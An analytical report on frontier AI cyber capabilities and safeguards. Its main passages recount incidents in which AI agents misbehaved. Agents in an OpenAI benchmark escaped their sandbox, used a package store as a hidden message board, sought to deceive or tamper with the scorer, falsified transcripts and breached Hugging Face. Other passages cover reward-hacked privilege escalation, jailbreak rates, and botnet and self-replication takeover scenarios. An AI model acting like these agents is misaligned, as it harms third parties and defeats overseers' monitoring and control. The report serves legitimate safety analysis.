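A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A thief would face no identity checks, filters or bans, and could train the refusals away. The other layers can fail gradually and the developer can repair them, but a theft of weights would be permanent. It would have the same effect as letting anyone download the model.

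In August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the "Critical" level, it strengthened encryption and other protections for the weights, according to its announcement at the time. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. The system card also lists limits on what can leave the network, tools to detect weights being copied out, and a programme to watch for dishonest insiders. These measures slow OpenAI's own researchers but hardly affect outside security workers.

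OpenAI describes the measures only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. In one of its own tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network, but a thief with a model of similar ability could look for whatever flaws remain.

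Someone can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against this technique, called distillation, for GPT-6.2.

### Astra's staged release

OpenAI had to choose how much to rely on each of these layers when it released Astra on 3 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model first, with other paying customers to follow, while people on the free and cheapest plans got no access. Even the first organisations had the full set of cyber safeguards. Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work at the start, with Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection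 to security.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra more widely, releasing it on 17 November to software developers and several classes of paying customer, including Plus subscribers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). It limited the version that refuses fewer cyber requests to customers separately approved for Daybreak Red. OpenAI has also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

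Anthropic gave almost no one access to Mythos Preview, whereas any OpenAI subscriber on the right plan can now use the model that did best on Zero Energy. OpenAI is relying on refusals, filters and bans to block access to the model's attack skills. Far more people get its other benefits this way, but one good universal jailbreak would matter much more than it would have for Mythos Preview.

### What does the law require?

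Most of these measures are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring them. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law requires a scheme like Daybreak or sets a minimum refusal rate.

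OpenAI's "Critical" level and its safeguards are company policy, and so are Anthropic's promises to give the US government early access to new models and tell it about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic says such rules should become binding and apply equally to all frontier developers.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US Department of Commerce ordered the Fable 5 suspension. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* concludes that the government could now suspend any frontier model without warning and with no exemption for allied countries. That is a lot to infer from one short-lived order, but the order does show that the government can force a model off the market even though no rule sets in advance how resistant to jailbreaks a model has to be.

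## What happens when anyone can download such a model?

The US government could force Fable 5 off the market because customers used it through services that Anthropic could switch off. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because anyone who has downloaded its parameters can run it on their own or rented computers and pass copies to others.

Three Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. These models still trail the best American ones in tests, so the danger from them depends largely on how fast they catch up.

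### Why the safeguards stop working

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Z.ai can filter requests on its own website, but an attacker can run a copy elsewhere. A company that rents out access to the model can ban a customer, but the customer can switch to another company.

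Refusals are trained into the model, so a downloaded copy still has them, but a little further training can remove them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, says this costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many attackers wouldn't have to do it themselves, because other people upload "uncensored" versions. Casper says a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 of them. Most are presumably much weaker than the models discussed here.

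Developers also can't recall a release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says current rules can't handle this problem. When Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every customer. If Z.ai found a similar problem in GLM, it could publish a safer version, but attackers could keep the old one.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer puts in place before release. For biological weapons, Casper recommends leaving dangerous research out of the training data. This is much harder for hacking, because learning how software fails also makes a model better at programming.

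Testers have barely needed to remove any safeguards so far. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, refused none of the attacks Irregular asked it to carry out, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with their finding about GLM-5.3.

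### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI estimates the gap by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on the network than a model seven months older that wasn't among the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

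AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its launch and before Moonshot had published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Not given as one figure |
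| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | None | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

(The zero for GLM-5.2 on running code comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.)

Kimi K3 finished the range once, just over three months after the launch of Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. The exploit results look worse for Kimi K3, since Mythos Preview could already run arbitrary code through 16 to 18 of the same flaws in April.

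The two institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the table exaggerates how much an attacker would lose by choosing Kimi K3. A criminal with an ordinary account would get the stronger American models with their safeguards on, and might well get more help from Kimi K3.

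Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview launched, and the model narrowed the gap in exploit development. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. CAISI separately estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

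### Will Astra's abilities be open in 2027?

According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC puts open models' lag at 4 to 6 months and infers that they will probably match Astra's cyber abilities sometime in 2027.

His deadline leaves ample time for open models to catch up. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would bring an open equivalent between early January and early April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the range would be mid-March to mid-June. Even with a ten-month lag, the longest AISI measured in 2025, both equivalents would arrive well before the end of 2027. The lag alone would make the prediction fail only if open models took nearly 16 months to match GPT-6 Astra.

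It is unclear whether the lag could grow that much. AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its estimate whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which is some evidence for Haigh's prediction. But Astra was another large jump, and open models may take longer to match it.

Whether restricting access to a model slows open competitors depends partly on how they catch up. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which means training it on their answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this unproven claim and says that Z.ai did not respond. If distillation explains much of the progress, restricting access to a model also slows its imitators, because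 they can't collect its answers. Restrictions will do little to slow Chinese companies if they are mostly making the progress themselves.

Haigh's prediction also requires somebody to publish the weights. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting restrictions. A developer might keep a much more dangerous model closed, or its government might require it to. But one company publishing such a model would be enough, and all three leading Chinese developers have published model weights.

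### Equal scores and equal attackers

An open model can match a closed one on a benchmark and still be a worse attacker. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym mostly tests work on known vulnerabilities, and Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, says the company gave the model unlimited time for each task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench.

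Memory can also inflate a score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by Irregular, including one in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Realtid reports that code GLM-5.3 had reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed. This method wouldn't reveal a real zero-day, because that flaw is in the original too.

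The Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by generating new web applications for its test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. So memory doesn't explain all of the open models' success. However, A Security's software gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model can plan an attack for itself.

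The open models fall further behind on longer attacks. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted-access version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81% of the objectives overall and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to cross from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while in separate assessments GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12. Irregular's tests were not identical, but the differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

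This is what we would expect, because each step in a long chain is another chance to fail. Open models will therefore probably match Astra on single skills some time before they can repeat its results on Zero Energy. Nobody has yet published an open-weight result for Zero Energy.

### What else does the attacker need?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes of fast memory, about as much as 44 top gaming graphics cards provide. GLM-5.2 is smaller, with 750 billion parameters according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but it would still need about 12 such cards, which few people have at home.

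They can rent it, though. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either version of Opus. The hardware requirement matters mainly to attackers who want to keep hosting companies from noticing them or to attack thousands of targets at once. A state or a rich criminal gang could afford the equipment.

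Skill is probably a bigger obstacle. The attacker has to connect the model to a harness and hacking tools, choose targets worth attacking, and turn a break-in into money. In most of these tests, the model also started with access to the network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and still measured a gap of only a few months. Once one person has built a good harness, others can copy it too.

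### Where will the worst incidents come from?

In an October 2026 paper, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argued that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would most likely involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. They defined "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that developers can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse by using every available layer of protection, but that open models have far fewer reliable protections. He expected an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

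The argument is plausible, since an attacker will prefer the model that is easier to misuse. But the prediction is broad, because it covers everything except well-protected closed models and models that attackers build or steal. It is also about terrorism, so an accident like the Hugging Face break-in would not count against it. And an attacker may still choose a closed model if it is much better. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used the company's own closed coding agent, after lying about the purpose of the work.

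### The case for open models

Defenders have good reasons to want models they can download. A bank or hospital may be unable to send its source code to an outside company, but it can run a downloaded model on its own systems, which noze's *GLM-5.3* calls the main advantage of open weights for a security chief. AISI adds that a provider can't alter or withdraw a model that an organisation runs itself, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder.

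Open models also help people who fail a trusted access check or can't afford the fees. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a service Z.ai launched that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. By 18 August, the company's public register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, although Z.ai's partners had submitted most of them and the details of only 53 were public.

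Woodward and Rogoyski make the political case for open-weight models, which they recommend as one hedge for countries that can't build their own. They note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the Fable 5 suspension cut off allied governments and businesses without warning. The best open models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them still depends on China for the next version, but nobody can take away the copy it already has.

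These benefits are strongest for models that are useful to defenders without being much more dangerous than what attackers already have. Publishing a model as capable as Astra would help the same defenders, but it would also permanently give every attacker a version with no working safeguards. The case for publishing GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't automatically extend to a model like Astra.

### What is the delay worth?

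The evidence so far suggests that restricting a closed model delays wide access to its individual cyber skills by roughly four to seven months. The delay for long, reliable attacks is probably longer, but nobody has measured it well. Either delay can end early if someone steals the weights or a rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

A few months can still be useful. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the head start that Mythos Preview gave them. A paper also covered in Mediafax's article estimated the gain by comparing 13 of those partners with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't use the model. The 13 disclosed about 36 extra flaws each per month, on a base of 29. When the comparison group was 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%, or roughly 12 flaws a month per partner. Over five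 months, these estimates amount to roughly 750 to 2,300 extra flaws across the 13. Anthropic chose the partners, so its selection may explain some of the difference.

The delay also limits how strong attackers' tools are at any moment. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the frontier model can. Defenders with access to frontier models would keep that advantage as long as the lag lasted, even though each ability would eventually reach everyone.

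But a vulnerability found during the head start is still dangerous until the software's maintainers write a fix and the people who run it install the fix. The head start helps organisations most if they update quickly, and much less if updating takes them longer than the head start lasts.

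## Have models attacked systems without permission?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Vetting users and withholding a model's weights don't prevent a model from misbehaving inside the company that made it.

Most of what we know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is by OpenAI, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident.

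### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known software flaws. Each agent had to turn one flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure what the models could do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal store of software packages, a product called Artifactory.

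Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The signals before July

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

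By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at around the same time, but the tests continued.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders did not discover that the agents had administrator control until the agents' traffic crashed the store a week after the alert.

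OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and rebuilt it. It removed a password the agents had all shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported the vulnerability to the store's maker, JFrog. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the most troubling because the responders had already worked out what was happening.

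### From 8 to 21 July

Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, the agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. That evening one of them started a new message board, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

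The break-in began the next day, when an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused Hugging Face's systems to expose internal credentials. Later that day, an agent ran its first command on those systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one foothold to administrator access in several clusters of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the units that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, private network and staff messaging system. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the software that customers use.

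Hugging Face caught the attack itself. It recorded more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of its timeline. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

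OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents then started breaking into its own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

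On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. This suggested that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

### Why did the agents attack?

About 1,200 agents used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

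METR found that the agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting the board. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the transcript check. If that is right, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated, and didn't need the attack even to cheat.

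OpenAI's account gives more emphasis to the agents' search for the answers themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. The agents' motive probably made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to replace its credentials either way.

METR describes agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so they weren't simply confused about what they were allowed to do. One agent took charge and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments because the results would help the group.

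OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no setting to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the computer and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Agents that had more time to work were also more likely to join the message board.

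### Isolation that failed and isolation that was missing

Other laboratories have had incidents too, though the agents didn't always have to break out of a test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Amodei calls the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere similar to the Hugging Face break-in but less severe.

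OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier meant to contain them, which is evidence of their ability. A model that attacks outsiders because somebody left a connection open has shown less skill at escaping, though it may harm its victims just as much. Preventing open connections mainly requires checking the configuration before each test, but those checks won't stop an agent that can find an unknown flaw in the barrier.

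In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found zero-days, but OpenAI had also given them a shared password and a service that could send requests beyond the sandbox. In an earlier, unrelated episode on 26 May, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens to set up a relay for their traffic. They didn't need to escape a sandbox, because OpenAI had given them internet access for a different purpose.

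Johnson also lists Meta among the companies whose agents hacked their way onto the open internet. Other cases involve Google and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Counting all of these as "escapes" would exaggerate how often models have broken out of a working sandbox.

### How often do models overstep in tests?

It is hard to tell from incidents how often models exceed their permissions, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing happened. AISI measured rates in two tests.

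AISI gave models live internet access for 122 runs, and 10 of those runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The count doesn't show how serious the actions were. But a developer may start thousands of runs in a week, and even a 4% rate would then produce unsanctioned actions every day.

The other test was a simulation, so no real system was at risk. A supply-chain attack compromises a target by tampering with software it gets from someone else. AISI looked for such attacks on systems the models did not have permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. As on Zero Energy, the models ran without OpenAI's cyber filters, according to The Next Web.

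Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but that doesn't prove it was more willing to break the rules. The test counted only completed attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted others and failed. Whether the gap comes from willingness or ability hardly matters to the target's owner, but it matters a lot to a developer. The developer could make a model less willing to attack by changing its training, whereas making it less able to attack would also make it less useful.

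### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face break-in did very little economic damage, but he thinks it was a mild version of something much worse. The botnet warning in his September essay was about a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment, meaning the tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't intend. He thought such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

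That window runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. Some accounts soften his words. Rai, for example, says he warned about "large parts of the internet", which is a more plausible claim.

Security specialists objected almost immediately. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said a complete takeover would be nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, complained that Amodei hadn't explained how the botnet would break in, persist or escape law enforcement.

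In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke out of a test environment, found new flaws and cooperated on a large scale. They also gained access to a company that supplies software and data to many others. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm of agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. But these agents broke deeply into only one company and used a few outside accounts, which is very far from controlling the internet.

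The models also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. They ran there and sent commands to the parts of Hugging Face's systems they had hijacked. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need what are effectively supercomputers.

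Tait's point is strong, but it doesn't rule out a botnet, because the hijacked devices would only have to follow the model's commands, not run the model themselves. They would stop receiving new commands once the developer shut the model down, so how long the model could control them would depend on how soon the developer noticed. OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

In Sabin's article, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out another limit. Ordinary botnets cost little to run, while a swarm of agents needs expensive computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost roughly $11 an hour, and at that rate 700 agents would cost about $180,000 a day. That would deter many criminals, but it wouldn't prevent a swarm from starting inside a laboratory that already pays for the computing power.

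### Anthropic's reply about small models

On 12 October, Anthropic tried to answer the objection that models are too large to spread. Its researchers tested models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, compared with trillions in the largest ones. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that these models could already do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic proposed that such models could gather enough computing power by hijacking many cheap internet-connected devices. Nobody could simply switch off such a botnet, because it would have no central point.

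The models replicated across a test network, but Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* notes that the network was emulated and the exploit was trivial. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied botnets for years, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but doubts they will do anything new. He thinks they will mainly take over work that humans do now. Martin was blunter and saw "vendor exaggeration".

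Anthropic suggested that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026) that the likelihood of models spreading like this is unknown, but neither zero nor guaranteed.

This research makes a persistent AI botnet more believable, but it supports a different scenario from the one in Amodei's essay. He worried about a swarm more capable than OpenAI's, whereas Anthropic's models were much less capable and would spread slowly. Anyone defending his original warning would have to explain how a swarm could be both as skilled as a frontier model and as hard to switch off as a small one.

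A slow botnet of cheap devices could still cause serious disruption. Bailey co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that worked without anything like a frontier model. In 2016, it disrupted Amazon, Twitter and other major services for many users by attacking a company that helps direct internet traffic.

### Would ordinary controls have been enough?

Matt Hartman, the former CISA official, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this somewhat reduces speed and capability. This implies that OpenAI's problem arose because it failed to apply known methods.

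Much of the evidence supports him. Giving every agent the same password was poor practice, and so was letting tests continue after the 27 June alert. OpenAI's monitoring also partly worked.

| Starting event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of the package store, 26 June | OpenAI takes the store offline, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents get back onto the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert that leads to the discovery, 19 July | 11 days |
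| Agents first extract Hugging Face's credentials, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access, 13 July | 2 days |
| Agents first extract Hugging Face's credentials, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 5½ hours |

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, although it had no warning and no control over the models. It ended the agents' access before OpenAI knew about the attack, which is a point in favour of ordinary network security. But within two days the agents had taken private code and a large number of credentials.

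The rebuild of 5 and 6 July is harder to reconcile with Hartman's account. By then OpenAI knew about the break-in and had fixed the causes it could identify, yet the agents were back online almost as soon as the tests resumed. Repairing each flaw after an agent has used it isn't enough if the agent can find another the next day. OpenAI now says that no single control should be assumed to hold, and that each needs independent controls behind it.

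The experts are probably right that the attack was preventable, and Martin is right that Amodei left out the crucial steps of his scenario. But the control the experts describe depends on people reacting to the first alert, and a rich company with expert staff didn't do that. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. According to Rai, he calls the incidents early warnings and says current systems can't yet cause damage on the scale that may be possible in a few years, although major incidents could begin in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the break-in "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

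### The pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and the models derived from it.

Wider pauses followed. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

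On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, however, links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later, so it had presumably lifted at least part of the pause.

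### Have the new controls been tested?

OpenAI is now putting risky agents in stronger sandboxes, with two independent layers of network restrictions. It is also expanding its use of AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. If staff receive an urgent alert and can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

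So far, most of the published evidence that these controls work comes from OpenAI. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack test infrastructure more than 100-fold. In another check, an AI reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it examined.

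These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the checks after it knew what the agents had done, and it describes some of them as preliminary. A monitor that catches a known attack may miss a new one. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when agents recruit each other, since one agent started the board that 1,200 later used.

The monitors also rely on models writing down what they intend to do. The agents in July did this very openly, but they also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. An outside test should settle this point before anyone relies heavily on the monitors.

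The escape of 20 September was an unplanned test of the newer defences, which partly worked. The agent got through one barrier, but OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. There were no reported break-ins at other companies.

METR wants independent investigators to study the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them, according to The Decoder. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, far longer than its six days at OpenAI. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. These evaluators could check whether staff actually stop a test when an alert arrives, which nobody can learn from a company's written procedures.

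## What have real attackers done with AI?

Unlike AISI, criminals and spies can't ask a developer to switch off a model's safeguards. They work with models they can buy, download or steal. In its analysis of 20 May 2026, Reuters reported that some security practitioners thought access to a model as good as Mythos Preview would not immediately let attackers carry out operations that had been out of their reach.

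An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official who now works for the security company Halcyon, said most threats still involved no AI. Criminals could already carry out a ransomware attack, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, in under an hour.

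The claim would still hold if an attacker used a model to do the same thing ten times as often or at a tenth of the cost. It also covers only the short term. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street thought the computing power and harness needed to get the best out of such a model were a barrier to entry, but expected that barrier to fall "pretty quickly".

### The espionage campaign of 2025

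In November 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the AI followed a script to map the targets' exposed systems, exploit vulnerabilities, move from machine to machine and analyse the information it found.

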